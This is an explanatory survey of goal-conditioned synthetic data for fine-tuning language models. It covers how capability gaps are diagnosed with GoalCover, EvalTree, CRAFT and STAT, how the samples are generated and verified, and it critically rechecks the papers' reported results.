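# Goal-conditioned synthetic data for fine-tuning language models: how it fills coverage gaps, how its quality is judged, and how it fails

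## What synthetic fine-tuning data is and what it means to condition it on a goal

Synthetic fine-tuning data is training material that a language model writes, wholly or partly, to further train itself or another model. Developers use it when the data they need is scarce, private or too expensive to commission from people. In the older practice, a model generates broad material and the developer hopes it covers the needed skills. Goal-conditioned generation instead starts from a stated capability. The developer identifies which part of it the existing data or the trained model lacks, then specifies that part in the request for new samples.

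### Samples, and two ways of training on them

A training sample for fine-tuning is usually a pair (x, y) of an input and a desired output. If a developer wants a model that summarizes legislation and keeps the monetary amounts, x is a bill and y is a good summary of it. BillSum, a public dataset, holds 23,455 such pairs from the US Congress. This example comes from *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which used BillSum to test GoalCover, a system for finding what a dataset lacks. The goal is to summarize bills well, and its subgoals include keeping the amounts and naming the affected parties.

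Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to the desired output. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training pushes down a number, the loss, that averages over the tokens of the answer. In the form that Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, use, it amounts to

L = −(1/|y|) · Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

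where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the input and the correct tokens before it. If a three-token answer gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 1.03. If training lifts the last of them to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.44. The formula has no term for importance. In a summary of 200 tokens, a token of an appropriation figure has the same weight as a token of an adjective, so amounts gain influence on the model mainly by turning up often in the samples.

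Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need a desired output for each input. The model writes several answers to an input, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Four summaries that score 4, 3, 3 and 2 thus get values of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely. When all the answers to an input score the same, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores, so the choice of inputs matters even when nobody supplies outputs.

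### Who writes the samples and who checks them

The teacher is the model that writes the samples, and the student is the model that trains on them. The teacher is often larger. Kessler and colleagues, for example, mostly used GPT-4o to teach open models of seven or eight billion parameters. A seed is an existing text or example that goes into the teacher's prompt as a starting point, such as a bill from BillSum. The teacher may write only the summary of a real bill, which is a form of distillation, or it may invent both the bill and the summary.

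A verifier accepts or rejects what the teacher writes. For monetary amounts, a short program can do much of the checking by extracting every dollar figure from the bill and searching for it in the summary. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an automated system that relies on checks of this kind. Its targets are constraints on an answer, such as repeating the instruction verbatim while using no commas, and a program checks whether each sample obeys them.

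A search for figures cannot check whether the summary attaches a sum to the right agency. For such questions, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores a text, usually against a list of written criteria called a rubric. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example criterion that the response "cites the controlling statute". The judge marks each criterion separately, so an answer can pass on its facts but fail on completeness. The judge also makes mistakes, which carry over into whatever a developer builds on its scores.

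### From Self-Instruct to chains of agents

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. At each step, their program prompted GPT-3 for new instructions, using eight from the pool as examples, six written by people and two generated. It added a new instruction only if its word overlap with every instruction already in the pool was below a threshold. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale that measures overlap with reference answers. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated samples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the samples had a valid instruction, input and output.

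The next step was to make the instructions harder. *WizardLM* (2023) used a method called Evol-Instruct to expand 52,000 existing instructions into 250,000 over four rounds. Five of its six rewriting prompts made an instruction more demanding, for example by adding a constraint or more steps of reasoning, and the sixth produced a new and rarer instruction in the same domain. For each instruction in each round, the program picked one of the six prompts at random with equal probability.

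*AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro et al., 2024) replaced the single prompt with a chain of groups of agents, which are language models with separate roles and sometimes tools such as a search engine. To teach reading comprehension, one agent turned a raw web article on uric acid into an argumentative passage, others wrote questions of set types about it, and a final group suggested and made changes that raised the difficulty. Similar chains for 17 skills produced 25 million pairs. After training on these pairs, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 54% higher on a test of school mathematics than its standard instruction-tuned version.

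All three methods left it largely to chance whether the samples matched what the dataset or student needed. Self-Instruct drew its examples at random, and Evol-Instruct drew its rewriting operation at random. AgentInstruct named the skill, but Mitra and colleagues expected randomly picked documents to cover the whole range of cases within it. None of the prompts included a measurement of what the dataset lacked or what the student got wrong. For the bill summarizer, new samples therefore roughly follow the seeds, so if few seed bills contain amounts, few generated bills will.

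A 2023 method listed in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aimed each round of generation at the categories the trained model most often mislabelled. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) is therefore a little too sweeping when it describes earlier work in general as giving little or no thought to the model that would train on the data.

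### The formal statement

Treat the teacher as a probability distribution p over the samples it might write in response to a prompt. Ordinary generation draws

(x, y) ~ p(x, y | seed)

and goal-conditioned generation draws

(x, y) ~ p(x, y | subgoal, evidence of the gap, seed).

For the summarizer, the subgoal is to keep monetary amounts. The evidence might be that the student drops amounts when a bill contains more than three of them, and the seed might be an appropriations bill. Without the evidence, the prompt names a skill but doesn't indicate where the student fails at it, which is roughly how AgentInstruct worked.

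The evidence can come from the existing data or from the student. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give their teacher the subgoal and a summary of why existing samples support it poorly. Gupta and colleagues use the student's failures on rubric criteria, so their samples are "conditioned on diagnosed weak capabilities rather than on the domain alone". *AutoSFT* uses new evaluation results in every round and generates nothing when no target is short of examples. Kessler and colleagues use the evidence less directly. Their prompt contains no diagnosis, but the student's performance determines which seeds the teacher gets.

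In many systems the teacher writes the question first and then answers it in a separate call, so the goal mainly affects the question, x. For example, Gupta and colleagues build questions around each weak capability but generate answers the same way in every method they compare. If the teacher itself makes mistakes with figures in long bills, this approach will produce well-targeted questions with faulty answers.

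*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* defines a targeted generator more strictly, as a function that takes a dataset and a student model fine-tuned on it and returns a new dataset. The same base model, fine-tuned on the new dataset, must perform better on average than the student. A procedure based on close analysis of the student's errors would therefore not count if it brought no improvement. It seems more useful to define the practice by what goes into the prompt and to test separately whether it improves performance.

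Gupta and colleagues ran such an experiment. For the control, they drew seed prompts uniformly from the same professional field, with no diagnosis, and kept the teacher, the budget of 1,000 samples and the training settings the same. Any advantage over this control therefore comes from the targeting and not from extra text about finance or law. The targeted data gave the best average for all four student models in finance and for three of them in law. For the fourth, the law result was within the noise of the best alternative.

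Goal-conditioned generation is easy to confuse with conditional prompting, which Long and colleagues describe. In conditional prompting, the developer gives the teacher model pairs of conditions and values, such as a topic, a length and a style. The aim is usually variety, and the values come from a list or a random draw. Developers can use the same method for goal-conditioned generation by basing the values on a diagnosis.

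The other is goal-conditioned supervised learning, which gives the goal to the model being trained. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded responses that already have scores and fits p(y | x, g), where g is a goal in words such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85". The user states a goal again when using the finished model, and no teacher has to write anything. In goal-conditioned generation, the goal stays in the teacher's prompt. The student trains on a bill and its summary and need not receive the subgoal as text.

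### Four properties of a dataset

Suppose the teacher writes 5,000 accurate summaries of bills that rename post offices. The set has perfect correctness but almost no relevance to the subgoal, because these bills contain no sums of money. Now suppose the developer replaces them with 5,000 accurate summaries of bills that each grant one lump sum to one agency. Every sample is relevant. The samples may also differ a good deal in agency, purpose and wording, which makes the set diverse. Its coverage is still poor, because it lacks sums spread over several years, spending caps and amendments that change an earlier figure, all of which the goal requires.

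Much of the literature draws these distinctions differently. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, use "quality" to mean how well samples fit the target task, including both correctness and relevance. They commonly compute a dataset's quality as the average of its samples' scores. This average doesn't show whether cases are missing, so a thousand copies of one perfect summary would get the top score. They found that quality matters most for inputs like those in training, that diversity matters most for inputs unlike them, and that the two often trade off.

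Their "diversity" in turn includes coverage. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) separates coverage, which it calls global diversity, from local diversity, the variation within each combination of factors. In a dataset of cat pictures, global diversity is the range of breeds, colours and settings, and local diversity is how much the pictures of, say, a red cat on a couch differ from one another. The paper also shows how the number of samples limits both. If a plan contains 200 combinations and the developer can generate only 100 samples, at most half of the combinations get one. With 800 samples, each combination can have four, which leaves room for variation within it.

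Improving one property of a dataset, such as correctness, can damage another, such as coverage. Suppose the teacher has a 0.95 probability of including each amount in its summary, independently of the rest, and a verifier rejects any summary with an amount missing. Summaries of bills with one amount pass 95% of the time, but for bills with twenty amounts the pass rate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The accepted set is more correct than the original but leans towards simple bills, away from the cases where the student most needs practice. In *NeMo Data Designer*, NVIDIA's open-source framework for building such datasets, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) warn that filtering can skew the intended mix in this way. They recommend comparing the accepted samples with the plan and adjusting the seeds and sampling conditions.

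### Risks

Generated datasets tend to lack variety. Long and colleagues observe that a plain request for data often produces very repetitive output, even at high randomness settings. Training on such data can also cause drift, a change in the model's behavior outside the stated goal. For example, a summarizer that learns to keep the amounts may also pick up its teacher model's turns of phrase. When models train round after round on the output of earlier models, their performance can degrade, which researchers call model collapse.

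## Finding which capabilities a dataset or a model lacks

A developer can look for a capability gap in the training data or in the trained model, called the student. In a data audit, an LLM judge, or sometimes a person, reads the samples before training and rates how well they support each subgoal. In a student test, the developer runs the model on a set of questions and groups its failures by the capability each question requires. The audit may save an expensive training run, but it doesn't account for what the student learned earlier. The test measures the student directly, but it needs questions with gradable answers, and missing data is not always the cause of a wrong answer.

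### Auditing the data against a goal

GoalCover, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues built at Microsoft, starts from a goal of a sentence or so. A language model writes questions that bring out what the developer has left unstated. For a medical assistant, these include which specialties it should cover and how strongly it should warn about drug interactions. The developer answers, the model writes follow-up questions, and the exchange continues until the specification covers the intended use. The model then splits the goal G into subgoals s₁ … sₖ that should meet three conditions:

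G = s₁ ∪ … ∪ sₖ

sᵢ ∩ sⱼ = ∅ for i ≠ j

|sᵢ| = 1

The subgoals together make up the whole goal, none overlap, and each is atomic, meaning a developer can test it by itself. Subgoals written as English phrases can't be as precise as the set notation implies. For the bill summarizer, "keeps monetary amounts" and "uses healthcare terms correctly" are separate skills, but summarizing a bill that funds Medicare requires both.

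An LLM judge then reads every sample against every subgoal and gives an alignment score A(x, y, s) between 0 and 1. The scale has six fixed points, from 0 for an irrelevant sample through 0.4 for weak alignment to 1 for a sample that directly demonstrates the capability. The judge also writes a short explanation of each score. The dataset's score for a subgoal is the mean over its N samples:

Ā(s) = (1/N) · Σᵢ A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s)

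If the mean score is below a threshold τ, another model call summarizes what the explanations for the samples scoring below τ have in common. In one test on bills, the summary was that the source texts lacked financial details and emphasized procedure. GoalCover can pass such a summary to a teacher as evidence of the gap. Each score takes one model call, so scoring 5,000 bills on three subgoals takes 15,000 calls.

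The BillSum results show why the method scores each subgoal separately. The sample averaged 0.769 for general legislative summaries, 0.577 for preserving monetary amounts and 0.232 for healthcare terminology. The mean of the three is 0.53, so a developer who checked only the mean against a threshold of 0.5 would accept the dataset and miss its weak support for healthcare.

The mean for a single subgoal can mislead too, because it mixes how many samples concern the subgoal with how good they are. A score of 0.232 could mean that every bill is a poor example of healthcare terminology, or that 23.2% of the bills are perfect examples and the rest are about something else. In a set of 5,000, the second case would give 1,160 perfect samples, which may be plenty for fine-tuning. For a specialized subgoal, the number of samples that score 0.8 or more would probably be a better guide than the mean.

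Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, audited a pool of about 7 million instructions without stating a particular goal. A language model tagged each instruction with the knowledge and skills it required. The researchers merged tags with nearly the same meaning and deleted those that occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 21,378 tags. The seeds for new data were instructions that had a tag occurring fewer than 200 times, were unusually difficult, or needed many skills.

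Tag counts can reveal rare topics that a developer wouldn't have thought to list, but they can't show whether a rare topic matters for a particular goal. Deleting the least frequent tags as noise may also hide the largest gaps. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on equal-sized samples from the selected seeds and the original pool. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on the seeds had a win rate of 6.4%, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on the original pool sample. Because the seeds were selected for both rarity and difficulty, the result doesn't show how much the rare tags contributed.

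### Deleting topics to test the audit

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested whether GoalCover's scores respond to gaps by creating gaps in samples from three datasets. They took 5,000 samples from BillSum, 5,000 from CodeAlpaca (programming instructions), and 1,000 from PubMedQA (biomedical questions). In each of six experiments, they deleted every sample that matched a list of keywords, such as "cardiac" and "ECG" for heart medicine, and compared the scores before and after. If the audit works, the score for the targeted subgoal should drop while the others stay about the same.

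| Deleted samples | Targeted subgoal | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that mention money | Monetary preservation | 0.577 | 0.400 | −30.8% |
| Health bills | Healthcare terminology | 0.232 | 0.022 | −90.6% |
| Machine-learning instructions | Machine-learning libraries | 0.090 | 0.076 | −15.5% |
| Web instructions | Web frameworks | 0.141 | 0.128 | −9.0% |
| Heart questions | Cardiology expertise | 0.068 | 0.050 | −26.3% |
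| Drug questions | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 | −19.4% |

The paper reports average drops of 25.6% for targeted subgoals and 2.1% for the others, but neither number matches its detailed results. The six changes above average a 31.9% drop, and the twelve changes for untargeted subgoals average a 1.6% rise. Most of that rise comes from the healthcare score, which went up by 21% after bills that mention money were deleted, presumably because health bills made up more of the remainder.

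The main finding holds after the correction, because the targeted subgoal still fell furthest in all six experiments. But the average fall depends heavily on the health bills, and without them it is 20.2%. In the medical set the absolute changes were only 0.018 and 0.009, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues warn against reading much into any single change. They attribute the low starting scores to PubMedQA's yes, no or maybe answers, which give the judge little specialist content to credit. This is useful to know before training a clinical assistant on PubMedQA.

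After a keyword filter removed bills about money, the remaining bills still averaged 0.400 for preserving monetary amounts. Either the keywords missed many relevant bills or the judge gave partial credit to summaries that had no amounts to preserve. If the judge gave partial credit, a threshold below 0.4 would fail to flag a dataset with no monetary amounts. The starting scores also don't represent BillSum as a whole, because about half of each test sample came from searches for the topics that were later deleted.

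In the experiments, the judge's scores changed when a topic was removed, but nobody trained a model on the reduced data to test whether it would lack the skill. A student model might already have learned the names of heart drugs in its original training. Real gaps can also be subtler than a missing topic, as when a dataset has many bills with amounts but none that amends an earlier amount. A separate experiment on financial summaries tested whether GoalCover's output helps training.

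Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did not test the clarifying questions. They wrote the subgoals themselves, based on what the questions and a developer's answers would be expected to produce. They argue that the clear difference between targeted and other subgoals indirectly supports the decomposition. This argument seems weak because they chose the subgoals and the keyword lists to match. If a developer's answers were vague, the subgoals might overlap or leave something out, and the experiment gives little evidence of how often that would happen.

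### Sorting a student's failures into a tree

Testing the student avoids guesswork about what it knows, but an overall test score, like an average over subgoals, can hide differences between skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding these differences without a hand-made list of categories. It reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

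EvalTree first prompts a language model to describe the capability that each question requires, leaving out the question's particular content. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists. A clustering algorithm then splits all the questions into between two and ten groups, choosing the number of groups that separates them best, and splits each group again. A language model names the groups from the bottom up, summarizing the names of the subgroups at each step. This produces a tree with all the questions at the root, broad capabilities below it and single questions at the ends.

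The student's accuracy at each node is measured on the questions beneath it. To decide whether a node is weak, EvalTree uses a binomial test, which gives the probability of a score that low or lower if the student's true accuracy were a chosen threshold τ. If τ is 60% and the student solves 8 of 20 questions, this probability is 5.7%, just above the usual 5% limit, so the node does not count as weak. If the student solves 40 of 100, which is also 40%, the probability is far below 0.1% and the node counts as weak.

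The program reports a weak node only if all its larger subgroups are weak too. If a student fails at abstract algebra but does well at arithmetic, the program moves down the tree instead of reporting "algebra" as the problem. Zeng and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests, so if 200 nodes had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, up to ten could look weak by chance, and a developer might spend part of the data budget on them.

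Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses to check EvalTree's output against, so Zeng and colleagues made up test results for an imaginary model. They planted ten weaknesses that made certain questions more likely to be marked wrong. EvalTree recovered these weaknesses better than two earlier methods did for most lengths of the list of weaknesses each method reported.

EvalTree's diagnosis can also guide training. A teacher model wrote two datasets of equal size, one for the weaknesses EvalTree had found and one for the general capability the benchmark tests. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the targeted data raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the general data. It also did slightly better than training on questions from the part of MATH used for the diagnosis. The test questions also came from MATH, so this experiment doesn't show whether the gains carry over to other kinds of question.

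### Using rubric criteria instead of whole prompts

EvalTree works well when an answer is either right or wrong, but a developer can't tell from a single score which part of a long legal answer needs work. CRAFT, from Gupta and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, therefore builds its tree out of rubric criteria. Each criterion becomes a separate item with its own description of the required capability.

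The rubrics came from PRBench, a collection experts wrote for professional work. It supplied 629 finance prompts with 10,806 criteria and 532 legal prompts with 9,637. The tree had six levels, with the field and PRBench's own categories at the top and clusters of similar capabilities below. To choose targets, the program searched from the top for nodes with very low pass rates and raised the pass-rate limit until it had enough nodes. A node needed more than 30 criteria to qualify. After selecting a node, the program excluded every node above and below it on the same branch.

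Even with 31 criteria, the standard error of a pass rate would be about nine percentage points if the criteria were independent and the student passed half of them. Picking the lowest pass rates among many nodes also favours nodes where the student did badly by chance. CRAFT has no equivalent of EvalTree's statistical test, so some of the weaknesses it targets are probably smaller than they look.

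Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree and with the untargeted control, which they call Random, all under the same budget of 1,000 samples. They tested four small open models on seven legal and six financial benchmarks, none of which they had used for the diagnosis. The table gives average accuracy in percent, though one financial benchmark measures word overlap instead.

| Field | Student | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
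|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance | Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Law | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Law | Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Law | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT's gains over Random range from 0.3 points, for two student models in law, to 8.4 points, for Qwen3-4B in finance. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.9 points in finance, from 36.6 to 42.5. CRAFT led in every setting except Qwen3-8B in law, where EvalTree's average was 0.6 points higher, a difference within the variation between runs. EvalTree beat Random in only five of the eight settings. This may be partly because PRBench has about 17 or 18 criteria per prompt, so a whole-prompt score discards much more information than it does on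 MATH.

Results also differed widely between the benchmarks that make up each average. In finance, the CRAFT version of Qwen3-8B scored 12.7 on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, while the Random version scored 21.8. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, CRAFT scored 36.5 and Random 48.8. CRAFT offset these lower scores with higher ones on three classification tasks, including FiQA-SA, which tests sentiment analysis of financial text, where it scored 82.1 and Random 71.8. For a model meant to read company accounts, the untargeted Random data was the better choice here, despite CRAFT's higher average.

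The paper gives no scores for the students before fine-tuning, so "worse" here means worse than the control. All three datasets may have improved a benchmark, or all three may have harmed it. The benchmarks also have short answers, while the diagnosis used long ones. They test whether the benefits spread to other tasks in the field, but don't directly measure whether the students improved on the criteria they had failed.

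The reported variation covers repeated answers from one trained model, but not the effect of generating the data again or repeating the training. This omission may matter, because the same CRAFT setting, Qwen3-4B in law, averages 53.0 in the main comparison and 50.4 in another experiment in the paper. That experiment compared CRAFT's flexible choice of tree level with fixed levels, and the flexible choice scored higher in all four settings. The finance results for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are strong evidence for targeting, but advantages of a point or less could easily disappear in a repetition.

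### Identifying the missing skill in an answer

Few fields have thousands of expert criteria. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) introduced STAT, a method that needs only a set of questions and a list of skills. The list has 128 mathematical skills, which an earlier project obtained by prompting a language model and clustering its answers. Another language model labelled each question in the MATH dataset with up to five of these skills.

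The student model first answers 1,000 questions. A reward model, trained to assess mathematical reasoning, scores each step of an answer between 0 and 1. A question counts as difficult if the final step's score or the average score across steps is 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. This method requires no answer key, and it can flag questions that the student answered correctly but with faulty reasoning. For 500 difficult questions, a stronger model reads the student's answer and names the missing skills, usually two or three. The resulting table, the Missing-Skill-Profile, shows how often the student lacked each skill.

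In one example, the student model handled the geometry of an ellipse question correctly but made a mistake when solving the final equation. A method that looks for similar questions would produce more practice with ellipses, while the Missing-Skill-Profile would lead to practice in solving equations. Across the study's three students, the most common missing skills were basic ones such as rearranging equations and arithmetic, even though the students had already trained on a great deal of mathematics.

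He and colleagues used the profile in two ways. STAT-Sel picks existing MATH questions that need the missing skills, and STAT-Syn has the teacher write new ones. The most useful control, Embed-Syn, has the same teacher write questions that resemble those the student found difficult. All three datasets had 9,500 question-answer pairs, while ordinary training used the 7,500 original pairs. The table shows the average of nine mathematics test scores.

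| Student | Before | Ordinary training | Embed-Syn | STAT-Sel | STAT-Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5 | 31.1 | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.3 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 20.4 |

On MATH alone, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 44.0% to 51.5% with STAT-Sel and 50.2% with STAT-Syn, but only to 44.8% with ordinary training. STAT-Syn beat Embed-Syn by 1.6 to 4.2 points on average, which is the best estimate of what the skill diagnosis added to synthetic data. The exact sizes are uncertain because about a third of STAT-Syn's total gain for Llama-3.2-3B comes from two 30-question contests, where one more solved question adds 3.3 points.

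STAT-Sel did almost as well as STAT-Syn without any new questions, which suggests that most of the benefit came from identifying which skills to train. A developer with a large pool of existing data may therefore get much of the gain by selecting from it, and generate new questions only for skills that the pool covers poorly.

Statistics can also help identify which skills a student lacks when it fails a question that needs several. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses DINA, a model from educational testing. DINA assumes that a student with all the required skills usually answers correctly, barring slips, and that a student who lacks any of them succeeds only by guessing. Suppose each skill has a prior probability of 0.5, slips occur 10% of the time and guesses succeed 20% of the time. The student solves a question that needs only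 skill A, then fails one that needs both A and B. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.72 that it has A and 0.22 that it has B, so the new data should target B.

In educational testing, researchers estimate the rates of slips and guesses from many test-takers. The paper diagnoses a single model, so it treats the results only as a rough guide for generating data. It also relies on a language model to label the skills each question needs.

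Du and colleagues looked for gaps in a model's answers instead of using a skill list. After the first rounds of generation for their dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, they fine-tuned a model and ran it on questions similar to their seeds. A stronger model compared each answer with a reference answer, described the missing knowledge or ability, and wrote new instructions to address it. Llama-3-8B trained on the full dataset of about 1.5 million samples reached a win rate of 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 22.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. They didn't test the diagnosis separately, so it is unknown how much it contributed to the improvement.

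Targeting a model's weaknesses doesn't always add much. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial procurement, compared 25,000 questions that the student had answered badly with 25,000 drawn at random from the full pool. The targeted questions did better, but only by a small margin, and the researchers didn't repeat the judging to check it. About 30% of the pool consisted of such questions, so the random set would have contained roughly 7,500 of them anyway. Diagnosing weaknesses probably helps most when failures are so rare that random sampling would seldom find them.

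### Combining the two diagnoses

A developer can compare the results of the data audit with the student's performance to judge whether new samples would help. If bills with amended amounts are scarce in the dataset and the student gets them wrong, adding samples is an obvious remedy. If they are scarce but the student handles them well, new samples would add little. If they are plentiful and the student still fails, the existing samples may contradict one another, contain mistakes or carry too little weight in training.

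When the agents in *AutoSFT* choose targets for generation, they consider both the student's scores and how much relevant data the pool contains. A capability with a high overall score can still become a target if the data lacks a particular combination of constraints. The agents also look for duplicated, conflicting or repairable samples. The system's reports show capabilities with fewer than ten test questions in a fainter colour, because differences on so few questions are likely to be noise.

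*AutoSFT* generates nothing for capabilities that already have ample data, but STAT's results suggest that this rule is too strict in general. STAT's students had already trained on MATH, yet they improved when they trained again on MATH questions selected to match their missing skills. A student can fail to learn from ample relevant data, so extra practice may still help, although the practice data needn't be synthetic.

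### Capabilities nobody listed, and mistakes by the judge

Every method here searches within a list, so its results depend on what the list contains. GoalCover scores only the subgoals drawn from the developer's answers. EvalTree can group the questions in a benchmark but can't find a weakness that none of them tests. CRAFT depends on the criteria that experts thought to write, and STAT depends on its list of 128 skills. If nobody thinks to include bills that strike out an earlier sum and insert a new one, a model that summarizes bills could pass every check and still report the wrong figure.

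Another way to find gaps is to generate the test questions as well. *Differences That Matter* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about images. An auditor model produces questions and altered images to find cases where the model being tested disagrees with a group of other models. Training on these cases substantially improved Gemma3-4B on the study's benchmarks, whereas training on the same images without the auditor helped only marginally on a few.

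This search has no answer key, so it assumes that a question usually makes sense and has an answer when the other models agree on it, and that the student is rarely right when all the others are wrong. The second assumption becomes less safe as the student gets stronger. If the student is better than the group at reading charts, its correct readings will be counted as failures, and training on the resulting data will teach it the group's mistakes.

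Judges also make mistakes when choosing skills from the list. When He and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to check the missing skills it had named, it confirmed only 70% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 43% of the same skills. The reward model's division of answers into difficult and not difficult matched their correctness 78% of the time. STAT still improved its students, probably because the profile combines hundreds of answers and random errors partly cancel out. A consistent bias would instead direct more data to the wrong skill in every round.

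Sometimes an apparent weakness comes from the grading. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4 appeared weak at "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", where it ranked well below much smaller models. They read the prompts in that group and found many toxic requests, which GPT-4 tended to refuse and the smaller models tended to answer. Voters had often preferred the answers to the refusals. A developer who generated training data to fix this supposed weakness would have taught the model to comply with toxic requests.

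## Writing new samples for a diagnosed gap

After finding a gap, a developer has to express it in a form that can steer the teacher. They can describe the missing data in the prompt, pick a sparse region on a numerical map of the existing samples, or pick a feature inside a model that no sample activates. The choice affects which cases the teacher will write. For example, a developer can describe any case they think of, but can only use a map to target places near existing samples.

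### Describing the gap in words

GoalCover, the auditing system from the previous section, gives the teacher the subgoal and a summary of the gap, and the teacher writes candidate samples. A second model, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues call the discriminator, scores each candidate on qualities such as correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the source. GoalCover keeps the candidate, discards it or has it revised, depending on the score.

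CRAFT's prompts contain more context. For each weak node in the capability tree, Gupta and colleagues give the teacher the node's description, some examples from it, and the descriptions of its parent and siblings. The sibling descriptions show the teacher which neighbouring skills to avoid, so that two similar nodes don't get much the same questions. The teacher writes 40 questions per node. A program then removes near-duplicates, measuring how similar two questions are by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words across the two.

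The following prompt, bill and summaries are an invented illustration of how this could work for the bill summarizer. The prompt combines the kinds of information that GoalCover and CRAFT supply:

> Write a short bill in the style of the US Congress and a summary of it. The sample should teach a model to keep every monetary amount in the summary and link it to the right purpose and year. Most bills in the existing samples contain no financial details, and the rest grant a single sum. None changes a sum in an earlier law. Include at least three amounts, one of which replaces an earlier figure. Leave out healthcare terms and deadlines, which other samples cover. Two existing samples follow to show the format.

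The teacher might write this bill:

> In section 4 of the Rural Bridges Act, strike "$40,000,000" and insert "$55,000,000". Of this amount, $5,000,000 is for inspections in fiscal year 2027 and $2,000,000 is for training inspectors.

The discriminator should reject the following summary of it:

> The bill provides $40 million for rural bridges, including $5 million for inspections in fiscal year 2027 and $2 million for training inspectors.

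All three figures appear in the bill, so a program that only checks whether the summary's figures occur in the source would accept them. But $40 million is the amount the bill removes. If the discriminator explains this, the teacher can write a version that should pass:

> The bill raises funding for rural bridges from $40 million to $55 million. The new total includes $5 million for inspections in fiscal year 2027 and $2 million for training inspectors.

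The term "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Fence* (2026) uses the term in that older sense when it describes a way to generate training data for guardrails, small models that screen for adversarial requests. A discriminator of this kind helps keep samples realistic, but on its own it could work against filling a gap. If no real bill in the dataset changes an earlier sum, the discriminator could learn to treat such a change as a sign that a bill is synthetic, and reject the samples the developer wants.

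A discriminator that checks the subgoal has the opposite effect. It conditions the data on the goal even if the prompt doesn't. If it accepts a sample with probability a(x, y, s), the accepted samples follow the distribution

q(x, y) ∝ p(x, y | prompt) · a(x, y, s)

Suppose 2% of the bills from a general prompt change an earlier sum, compared with 80% of those from the targeted prompt above, and the discriminator accepts only such bills. The developer then needs about 50 drafts per accepted sample with the general prompt and 1.25 with the targeted one. Here the targeted prompt mainly saves money, but it becomes essential when the teacher would almost never write the case without being asked.

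GoalCover's discriminator produces the same kind of alignment score as its audit. Adding the accepted samples therefore raises the dataset's coverage score almost automatically, so only testing the trained student can show whether the gap has closed.

### Generating into sparse regions of a map

*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, from IBM Research, describes EmbedSDG, a method that doesn't require anyone to name the gap. It looks for areas where the student model's training data is sparse and generates samples there. The student must already have been fine-tuned on a known dataset.

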